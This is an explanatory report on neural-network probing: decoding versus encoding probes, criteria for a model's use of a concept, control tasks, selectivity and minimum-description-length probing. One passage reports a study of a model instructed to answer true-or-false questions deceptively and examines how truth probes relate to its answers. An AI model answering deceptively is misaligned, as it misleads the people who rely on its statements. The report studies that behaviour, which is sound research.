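# Decoding concepts from activations versus predicting activations from concepts

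## Two directions of prediction, and what it means for a model to use a concept

Researchers who study neural networks often want to know whether a network represents a concept that people have a name for, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, who is speaking in a recording, or whether a statement is true. The network learns any such concepts during training and stores them in large arrays of unlabelled numbers. To look for a concept, researchers collect inputs that people have labelled for it, record the network's internal state on each input, and test for a statistical relation between the states and the labels.

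One method trains a small model to predict a concept's label from a network's internal state, and the opposite method trains a model to predict the internal state from the label. Both use the same data but measure different things, and neither alone can show whether the network uses the concept.

### Inside a model that fills in a verb

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us" as a test case. The missing verb should be "waves" because the subject, "man", is singular. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "children", would wrongly predict "wave".

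BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained to fill gaps of this kind. It splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list, drawing on the lists of the other tokens. The smaller standard version of BERT has twelve layers, and each list has 768 numbers. The model uses the final list at the gap to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

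The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an *activation*, written x, and can be pictured as a point in a space with 768 axes. Running several thousand sentences through BERT and recording the activation at the gap in layer six each time produces a cloud of points. For each point, the researcher also has a label that BERT never receives, which records whether the subject of that sentence is singular or plural. That property is the *concept*, written y. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, require that the labels be defined independently of the system under study. These labels meet that requirement because a grammarian could assign them without knowing about BERT.

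Picking layer six divides the model into the layers upstream, which produce x from the sentence, and the layers downstream, which produce the choice of verb from x. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, divide the brain in the same way and warn that the researcher chooses where to divide it. If the researcher looks at a later stage instead, processing that was downstream becomes upstream. A finding about grammatical number in BERT is therefore always about a particular place in the model.

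### Fitting and testing the two mappings

A *decoding probe* maps x to y. In its most common form it multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the subject is plural:

P(plural | x) = σ(w·x + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. BERT's own weights stay fixed throughout. The usual score is accuracy: the share of new sentences for which the probe picks the right label.

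An *encoding probe* maps y to x, so its output is a whole activation, 768 numbers at once. The linear version is x̂ = a + By, and training chooses a and B to make the squared distance between x̂ and the true x as small as possible. With one two-valued concept there is little for such a probe to do. It can make only two predictions, and the best two are the average activation for singular subjects and the average activation for plural ones. Studies normally supply many concepts together. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give their probe part of speech, position in the sentence, depth in the syntax tree and a numerical summary of the word itself, and fit it by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They score it by *unexplained variance*,

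1 − R² = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the probe predicts every activation exactly, and a score of 1 means that it does no better than guessing the average each time.

Both scores are meaningful only when computed on held-out data, meaning inputs that were not used for fitting. A probe with 768 adjustable weights can fit a few hundred sentences perfectly even if the labels are random. The choice of held-out data also limits what conclusions the score can support. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder that distinguishes a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. Success on new recordings of brain activity for the same two pictures shows only that the pictures evoke different activity, which is true even in the retina. To support a claim about cats and dogs in general, the decoder has to be tested on pictures of other cats and dogs.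 Similarly, if "man" and "children" appear in both the training and test sentences when probing BERT for grammatical number, the probe may have just memorized which nouns are singular and which are plural.

In practice, the two probes differ in how they treat everything else in the activation. According to Ivanova and colleagues, a decoder can ignore all other sources of variance, while an encoder measures how much of the variance the concept explains. Suppose that a plural subject shifts the activation slightly in one fixed direction, and that the topic of the sentence, the neighbouring words and the position of the gap shift it much further in many other directions. A decoding probe can pick out the one direction and predict grammatical number with perfect accuracy, but an encoding probe that receives only grammatical number will leave nearly all the variance unexplained.

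### Three claims that do not imply one another

Saying that a network "has" a concept can mean any of three things. The concept may be *available*, meaning that a probe can decode it from the activations. It may account for much of how the activations vary across inputs. Or the model may *use* it, meaning that changing the concept's representation inside the network would change the output to match.

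An example from outside computing shows how much these can differ. A nurse reads a handwritten chart before giving each patient a medicine. The charts differ mostly in handwriting, because several doctors write them and one scrawls. Anyone who knows the ward can tell who wrote a page, and could predict much of how the page looks from the doctor's name, but the nurse ignores who wrote it. Each chart also has a box for penicillin allergy. A tick there barely changes the page, and knowing that a patient is allergic would not help anyone predict the rest of the ink, but the nurse uses it to choose the medicine. A faint code at the foot of the sheet identifies the batch of paper. The code is legible and takes up almost no room, and nothing on the ward depends on it.

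The doctor, the allergy and the paper batch are all available from the pages, but only the doctor accounts for much of the variation, and the nurse uses only the allergy. Studying the pages alone can't show which one the nurse uses. Somebody has to rub out an allergy tick and see which bottle the nurse reaches for. Use also depends on the behaviour being studied, because a nurse whose job was to phone the prescribing doctor with queries would rely on the handwriting.

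Real networks can resemble the ward example. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two unrelated properties of the same input, one easy to compute and one hard. The networks learned to output both without error on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, each property was needed only for its own output, yet the easy one still accounted for far more of the variance. Judging importance by variance would therefore have made the hard property seem minor, even though half of the network's task depended on it.

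A system can even use a concept that researchers' probes fail to decode from its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while the data stay encrypted. A system built that way could add up salaries correctly even though no probe that a researcher would think to train could recover a single salary from its internal state. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the concept plays no part, though nobody suggests that language models learn to encrypt their activations.

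### A definition of representation that includes use

Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word "representation" for something that a system both carries and acts on, but machine learning papers apply it to any activation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that on this loose usage every causal step between input and output counts as a representation, so calling something a representation no longer helps explain anything. Harding tries to make the stricter sense testable in language models, and sets three criteria.

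*Information* requires that the activations bear information about the property. Harding tests this with a decoding probe, and the reason that a probe is enough lies in a short inequality. The mutual information between activation and concept is

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x),

where H(y) measures how uncertain the label is beforehand and H(y | x) how uncertain it remains once the activation is known. No probe can have an expected cross-entropy loss lower than H(y | x). It follows that I(x; y) is at least H(y) minus the probe's loss, and a probe that does well on held-out inputs is evidence of at least that much information. A probe that does badly shows little, because a better one may exist.

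*Use* requires that the system draw on this information to perform its task. To test for use, researchers alter the activation so that it carries less information about the property, without changing what it carries about other properties, and see whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Harding gives the example of a model that must continue "the man with the children" and at first gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the alteration leaves the two at 50% each, the model was using grammatical number. If it produces 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may well have got worse, but the model still favours the singular and only the tense has changed. The alteration must leave other properties alone because it might otherwise also scramble the model's information about which noun is the subject, and the verb would then be wrong for a reason unrelated to whether "man" is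 singular.

*Misrepresentation* requires that an activation could in principle represent the property incorrectly. Harding imagines that BERT has rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it treated "waltzes" as a verb. If the suspicion is right, pushing the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces the general requirement to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If an internal state stood for whatever triggers it, a state triggered by dogs, and occasionally by a fox at dusk, would stand for "dog or fox at dusk" and could never be mistaken.

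Yetman accepts something close to Information and Use but rejects the criterion of misrepresentation. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly still works for a driver who stays on the highways, so the map's accuracy or inaccuracy does not by itself explain whether the driver succeeds. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because a map should help explain every journey its owner makes. This is an attractive account of what representations are, but an experiment shows use only in the task that was tested, so it supports Harding's narrower claim. Misrepresentation also matters when interpreting a decoding probe's accuracy score, which counts every mismatch with the human-supplied labels as an error. A mismatch can mean either that the probe misread the activation or that the activation carries the wrong value.

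The working definition from here on keeps Information and Use and allows for error. A model represents a concept, at a given layer and for a given task, when two conditions hold. First, a decoding probe can read the concept from new activations at that layer. Second, altering the activations with respect to that concept, while altering as little else as possible, changes the output in the matching way. Lampinen and colleagues use nearly the same two conditions, which they describe as the pragmatic view among neuroscientists. The definition does not depend on how much of the variation in the activations the concept accounts for.

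### From brain scans to language models

Both directions come from brain research. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) compares them using two studies of vision. Functional MRI records a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. In 2003, David Cox and Robert Savoy showed people pictures of birds, chairs, garden gnomes, teapots and other objects, and trained classifiers to identify the category from the pattern of activity across the visual cortex. In 2008, Kay and colleagues instead predicted activity from image features. They described photographs of natural scenes by the position, orientation and fineness of the detail in them, and fitted weights that predicted how strongly each voxel would respond to photographs not used in the fitting. Naselaris and colleagues find that the two directions work about equally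 well for testing whether a brain region holds any information about a set of features, because reliable prediction in one direction implies that some prediction is possible in the other.

Around 2016, several groups carried the idea over to artificial networks, but mainly the decoding half. Ivanova and colleagues observed in 2021 that the vast majority of probes on artificial networks were decoders. When Shen and colleagues proposed the "encoding probe" under that name in 2026, they still presented it as a reversal of standard practice.

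Noise limits how well any encoding model can score on brain data, because the same photograph evokes slightly different brain activity each time it is shown. A trained network, run in the ordinary way, computes the same activation every time it is given the same sentence. Whatever an encoding probe leaves unexplained in a network is therefore structure that the probe missed because of its choice of concepts, its linear form or its limited training data.

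The terms for the two directions are confusing. Many neuroscientists call a model that predicts activity from the stimulus a forward model, since the stimulus comes first and causes the activity. Shen and colleagues call that same mapping the reverse direction, which makes decoding the forward one. "Encoder" is even more confusing. In Harding's paper, the encoder is the part of the language model upstream of the chosen layer. Engineers call BERT's building blocks encoder blocks and those of the GPT models decoder blocks, whatever a researcher is probing for. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, has an encoder that computes from the activation how strongly each direction is present. This encoder runs the same way as a decoding probe, while the autoencoder's decoder rebuilds the activation and runs the same way as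 an encoding probe. When a paper reports that a model "encodes" number, the claim often means only that a decoding probe succeeded.

In this report, "decoding" means predicting the concept y from the activation x, and "encoding" means predicting the activation from the concept. We call a concept "available" if a decoding probe can read it, and "used" only if it has passed a test by intervention.

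## What a decoding probe's accuracy shows

A decoding probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. For example, the raw input may already contain all the information that the probe finds. Yet researchers have often concluded from high accuracy that the network has learned a concept or relies on it, and not just that the concept is available.

### Fitting a probe at every layer

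Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to follow what happens between the input and output of an image classifier. They fitted a separate probe at every layer, softmax(Wx + b), where W has one row of weights for each image category and softmax extends σ from two categories to many. They compared the probes to thermometers in many places at once, because fitting them does not change the network. The loss of such a probe is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and differences in score between layers come from the activations rather than from luck in fitting.

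The main example was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories. A linear probe on the raw pixels chose the wrong category 99% of the time. The error rate fell after almost every one of the network's sixteen blocks of layers, reaching 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. Training directly pushes only the last layer to be linearly readable, so the steady improvement in earlier layers was a by-product.

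The procedure for a language model is similar. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests whether a model's activations, recorded before it writes any code, can be used to predict whether the code will work. The researchers gave the model programming tasks and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. The model then wrote its program, and they labelled the activation "pass" or "fail" according to the task's unit tests. A linear probe fitted on some tasks and tested on others reached an average AUC of 0.881 over 50 random splits. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen pass higher than a randomly chosen fail, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe has to score above that to show that the activations contain more than information about prompt length.

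The researcher also has to choose which layer to probe. In language models, accuracy often peaks in the middle layers, but *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) warns that the peak's location varies with the model and the concept, and that a poorly chosen layer can make information look absent when it is present. Fitting a probe at every layer avoids this problem, as long as the researcher uses separate data to pick the best layer and to compute the final score.

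A probe's accuracy depends on how the concept is labelled as much as on which layer is probed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model did store the board linearly, in terms of "mine" and "yours", but the low accuracy of the first probes suggested that it didn't.

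### The case for decoding

Kriegeskorte and Douglas defend decoding as a statistical test. Classical tests for a difference between two sets of activity patterns assume that the noise follows a particular distribution, and if that assumption is false, they may detect a difference that does not exist. A decoder also relies on assumptions, but if they are false, it predicts held-out data less accurately. It is therefore more likely to miss information that is present than to detect information that is absent, so accuracy clearly above chance on held-out data is sound evidence that the activity patterns contain the information.

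A linear probe also resembles whatever reads the activations next. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a linear decoder can recover a concept, a single neuron that receives enough of the pattern could too. Some neuroscientists call such information "explicit". The resemblance is closer in a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and the GPT models. The step that copies information from one token to another multiplies activations by a fixed matrix, and so does the final step, which turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that a feature read through such a step must lie in the same directions in every context. The proof assumes that something reads the feature linearly, so it cannot show that networks use only linear features, but it helps explain why linear probes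 succeed so often in networks that are far from linear overall.

Yetman interprets a successful linear probe as showing that the information is present and in a form the network could use.

### Decoding from the retina

A network cannot create information about its input. If a later layer x₂ depends on the input only through an earlier layer x₁, then the *data processing inequality* of information theory gives

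I(x₂; y) ≤ I(x₁; y).

A powerful enough probe on the earlier layer could repeat the network's computation up to the later one and then do whatever the later probe does. Therefore, if a probe can decode something late in the network, some stronger probe can decode it from any earlier layer or from the pixels. Although the linear probe did better at ResNet-50's last block, that block had no more information about the category than the photograph did.

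Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the raw computer code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape. The neuroscientist David Cox makes the same point about the eye, in a passage that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) quote in *Decoding the Brain*. The cells that send signals out of the retina carry all the information the visual system can act on, but in a format that later neurons cannot easily use. Nobody would conclude that the retina represents chairs just because a good enough decoder attached to the optic nerve could tell chairs from teapots.

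In a transformer, the inequality applies to a whole layer, not to one token's activation. Before BERT's first attention operation, the activation at the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" contains no information about the subject. Later layers bring that information in from "man". If a probe's accuracy at the gap improves from layer to layer, the improvement may therefore reflect the arrival of information as well as a change in its format.

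Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn the argument against probing itself. Let s be a sentence and x the full set of BERT's activations for it. Then

I(s; y) ≥ I(x; y) ≥ I(s; y).

The first inequality holds because BERT computes x from s. The second holds because x determines s, provided no two sentences produce identical activations. Identical activations are very unlikely when activations are long lists of real numbers. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. We would therefore learn about English grammar from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

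They conclude that if the aim is to measure information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however large, because it gives the tightest lower bound. In terms of information, learning the task from the activations is no different from finding the answer in them, so this use of probes is not undermined by critics' worry that a large probe may have "just learned the task" by itself.

Their experiments used deep networks to probe a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, and compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was initially 3.61 bits, and fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's activation. BERT's activation reduced uncertainty more than the fastText vector in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 9% of the initial uncertainty. In Turkish it reduced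 uncertainty by 4% less. But BERT's activation also identifies the word, so it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the fastText vector does, and even these powerful probes must have missed some of it. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages, but by no more than 12%. Part of speech is a popular concept in probing studies, but it depends so much on the word alone that it is a poor test of what a network does with context.

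### What a linear restriction adds, and where it misleads

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information easier to extract, even though it cannot add any. This is the best reply to their own argument and the reason to restrict the probe. A linear probe fails on the pixels but succeeds on ResNet-50's last block, so the network has made the information easier to extract. With an unrestricted probe, this difference disappears. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that if a probe can approximate any function, a positive result may be due to the probe's own power.

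Researchers have no agreed measure of how easy a concept is to extract. Counting a probe's layers doesn't work, because a network with one very wide hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function. Requiring the probe to be linear is a convenient cutoff, but it can exclude information that later layers can use or include information that they can't.

A linear probe is too strict a test when later layers are nonlinear. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers in modular (clock-like) arithmetic, replacing its usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the activations feeding that network got about 20%. In other training runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. Nonlinear probes can also miss something that matters to the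 output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in which researchers steered the output with vectors that summarised a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the steering worked although three decoders, including a two-layer probe, had all failed to decode the answer.

The opposite problem arises because a linear probe can use so many different directions. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough network with random weights. In their simulation, an untrained network scrambled the two coordinates of a point, and a linear probe recovered them almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. They then probed DINOv3, an image model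 trained without labels, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The probe explained 88% of the variance in position. In a copy of the model with random weights, it explained 33%, or 66% with a better-tuned penalty on the probe's weights. Training clearly helped, especially with the small animals, but it accounted for only part of the 88%. Alain and Bengio had already seen this effect in a network for recognising handwritten digits, where passing the images through untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

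### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues find that researchers throughout brain imaging rely on an inference they call the *decoder's dictum*, which holds that if information can be decoded from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. They reconstruct the reasoning as follows. Successful decoding shows that the information is latent in the activity. If the brain represents something in a code, there must be a way to decode it. A representation carries information in a form the system can use. Linear classifiers read neural signals in a way that resembles how the brain reads them, so the brain can read whatever a linear classifier can.

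They reject the last step because a linear classifier is "informationally greedy", meaning it will use any combination of inputs that separates the two conditions, whether or not anything in the brain uses that combination. This is true even though neurons may well add up their inputs linearly.

The visual system provides a test of whether decoding accuracy shows which brain region specializes in a feature, because neuroscientists know a good deal about it from other methods. Most cells in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, are sensitive to motion. A decoder ought therefore to do better in V5/MT+, but in a 2009 brain-imaging study it classified motion with 65% accuracy there and 86% in V1. Later work traced the difference to a bias in how strongly the early visual areas respond to different directions.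 This bias is absent in V5/MT+ and probably has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. Researchers who looked for the region most specialized for motion by choosing the highest accuracy would have wrongly picked V1.

Low accuracy can also mislead, because a probe can fail to detect information that is present. For example, single-cell recordings in macaques show that certain patches of cortex strongly represent face identity, but decoders using brain scans could not recover identity from those patches.

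Some of this does not carry over to artificial networks. A voxel combines the activity of many neurons, which partly explains the puzzles about V1, whereas a researcher can read every number in a network's activation exactly. But a classifier can still exploit any information that correlates with the concept, and 768 exact numbers may offer more of it than a few hundred noisy voxels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that detects how common a word is, because the two are correlated. Comparing scores between concepts is also no more reliable than comparing them between brain regions. Shen and colleagues decoded the speaker from wav2vec2, a speech model, with 94.5% accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3%, but this does not mean that the speaker is more important to the model.

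### Probing for properties that training made useless

With a network, unlike a brain, researchers can control which information is useful during training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they selected the roughly 70,000 in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so a network trained on them cannot use it to choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample in which tense did vary. They then froze both networks and trained a small nonlinear probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences. They did the same for grammatical number, using pairs with only singular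 subjects or only singular objects. To rule out memorisation, they ensured that no word that revealed the answer appeared in both the probe's training data and its test data.

Ravichander and colleagues tested four types of network. These are the probe accuracies for one that reads a sentence in both directions and averages its activations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property probed | Property varied during training | Property held constant |
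|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all twelve comparisons the largest drop was 2.6 percentage points, and in two of them accuracy rose.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text and which already reflect tense and number. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61% in the averaging network. Whether tense had varied in training still made almost no difference. In another experiment, the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant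 to the task. Shrinking the network lowered the probe's accuracy without harming performance on the task, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have room for it, as modern language models do.

The experiment shows that the probe's accuracy would be about the same whether or not a network trained on ordinary sentences uses tense, so it does not prove that such a network ignores tense. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe is more informative than a successful one, but the Othello probes are a reason to be careful about interpreting failures too.

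*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) reports a similar result for small networks that had learned to compute between one and sixteen mathematical properties. For properties the networks had not learned, linear probes on the final layer explained an average of 21% of the variance in networks trained on one property and 31% in networks trained on eight. When asked directly for unfamiliar properties, the networks were right only 12–17% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 33%.

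### Readable but unused in large language models

Retraining a large language model with one property held constant would be very expensive. A cheaper test looks only at the cases the model gets wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to report the right value from among several competing ones. When it gave the wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer still picked out the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 73%, for the errors of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The correct answer could usually be decoded even when the model's output was wrong, but this doesn't show that the model made no use of it, because something else in the activation may have outweighed it.

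In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied snapshots from throughout the training of Pythia models at six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly at every size (AUC of at least 0.99). The largest model's own answers were close to chance early in training and reached an AUC of 0.91 only at the end. Xun then altered the activations along the direction that the probe reads, by adding the probe's weight vector to them. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, this moved the answers no more than adding random vectors did. In four it moved them the wrong way, and in one it had the intended effect. The null results are weak evidence, because a probe's weights need not point in the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

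Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found more mixed results in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into learned directions, then ranked these directions by how heavily a truth probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top directions appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared directions flipped 13–27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for directions that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. The accurate truth probe was therefore using some features that drive the answer and others that hardly affect it, which its accuracy did not reveal.

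There is also evidence that experiments of this kind understate how much models use the information probes can read. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) removed a probe's direction at every layer of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models that were judging the quality of texts, and their judgements barely changed. But according to *Refit the Probe* (2026), deleting one direction does not remove the information, because a new probe can find it in the remaining directions. *Refit the Probe* erased the whole subspace, so that no linear probe it fitted could recover the concept, and found that the models' performance did depend on the erased information.

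## Control tasks, selectivity and other checks on a decoding probe

A probe that reads part of speech from activations with 97% accuracy may succeed because the network worked out each word's function from the sentence. But if the activations merely identify the word, the probe can learn from its labelled examples that "man" is nearly always a noun, even if the network hasn't worked out any grammar. Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by replacing the labels, scoring the probe differently, subtracting what can be predicted from the word alone, or replacing the trained network with an untrained one. These checks sometimes give opposite answers on the same activations, so it matters what each one measures.

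### Random labels that a probe can only memorise

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pair a real task, such as tagging each word in newspaper text with one of 45 parts of speech, with a *control task*. For the control task, they draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and give every occurrence of the word that tag. "Man" might be tagged as a past-tense verb and "waves" as a preposition. They draw common tags more often than rare ones so that the mix of tags resembles that of the real task.

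No rule of grammar predicts these labels, and nothing in a language model's training would teach them. To predict them, the probe has to identify the word from the activation and memorize the word's tag. Each word's tag is fixed, so this also works on new sentences, but only for words that occurred in the probe's training data. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

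Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo has a bottom layer of word vectors that ignore context and two layers above it that take in the rest of the sentence. These are the results for the first of those two layers:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
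| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one, so nearly all the extra capacity went into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task and more than tripled selectivity. The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably help.

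The larger probe often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself, so its output no longer reflected a distinction in ELMo's representations.

On harder tasks, greater selectivity comes with lower accuracy. When the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words) scored 89.0%, with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, but 93.0% on the control task. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, the most accurate one had hidden layers, so ELMo may store some syntax in a form that the bilinear probe can't extract.

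### When selectivity reverses a ranking of layers

Several groups had found that part of speech was easier to decode from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0).

From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 points on the control task. The second layer is therefore more selective only because word identity is harder to decode from it. Hewitt and Liang offer the alternative hypothesis that the first layer's small lead in real-task accuracy comes from probes using word identity as a shortcut. The figures do not show that the second layer holds more grammar.

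The same comparison suggests that training added something to the second layer, which accuracy alone might not show. Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's word vectors through contextual layers with random weights. A linear probe on this untrained version scored 96.3%, almost as high as on the trained second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. The probe on the untrained network could rely much more on word identity than the probe on the trained one.

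### Whether "the probe learned the task" is a real alternative

Pimentel and colleagues, who hold that probes measure information and that the most accurate probe measures it best, call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply by splitting the probe's cross-entropy loss into three terms:

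loss = H(y) − I(x; y) + KL.

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true probability of each label given the activation. H(y) is the same for every probe, so a low loss can mean that the activations contain a lot of information about the label or that the probe's probabilities are close to the true ones.

Each side is right about a different use of probes. A good score on new data shows that the information is there. But when two layers get different scores, the difference may come from the information or the KL term, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

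Pimentel and colleagues use a different control, which keeps the true labels and degrades the activation. Their control function c replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word, and the *gain* is I(x; y) − I(c(x); y), the information that context adds. Zhu and Rudzicz prove that gain and selectivity have the same error up to a constant if both are computed from losses. They conclude that randomising the labels is equivalent to randomising the activations.

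The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's task each word determines its label, and the activation identifies the word. This is how a linear probe gets 71% of the labels right. The experiments also give the equivalence little support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one based on accuracy and one on loss, correlated no better. More likely, all of these criteria are noisy guides to choosing a probe.

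*Probing via Prompting* (2022) queried a language model through a trained prompt instead of attaching a classifier, and still got 74.48% of the control task's random tags right. Selectivity would rank prompting last among the methods tested, although the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite. The representation may help in learning even random labels, so a high control score can't be attributed entirely to the probe.

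### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps the probe but replaces accuracy with a measure of the effort needed to achieve it. In its setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is one bit if the probe gave the label 50%, and 0.15 bits if it gave 90%.

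Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so the cost of the probe has to count too. In the *online code*, Alice and Bob train it together as the labels arrive. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total codelength is

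L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose Alice has 800 binary labels. In one case they record whether a noun is singular or plural, and in the other they are assigned to words at random.

| Labels sent | Cost for singular or plural | Cost for random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 × 1.00 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.00 = 100 bits |
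| 101–200 | 100 × 0.30 = 30 bits | 100 × 0.90 = 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 × 0.15 = 30 bits | 200 × 0.70 = 140 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 × 0.10 = 40 bits | 400 × 0.30 = 120 bits |
| Total | 200 bits | 450 bits |

Probes trained on all 800 examples might be equally accurate on both tasks. The codelengths differ because the probe learns a regularity in grammatical number after a hundred examples, but it can learn a word's random label only from examples of that word.

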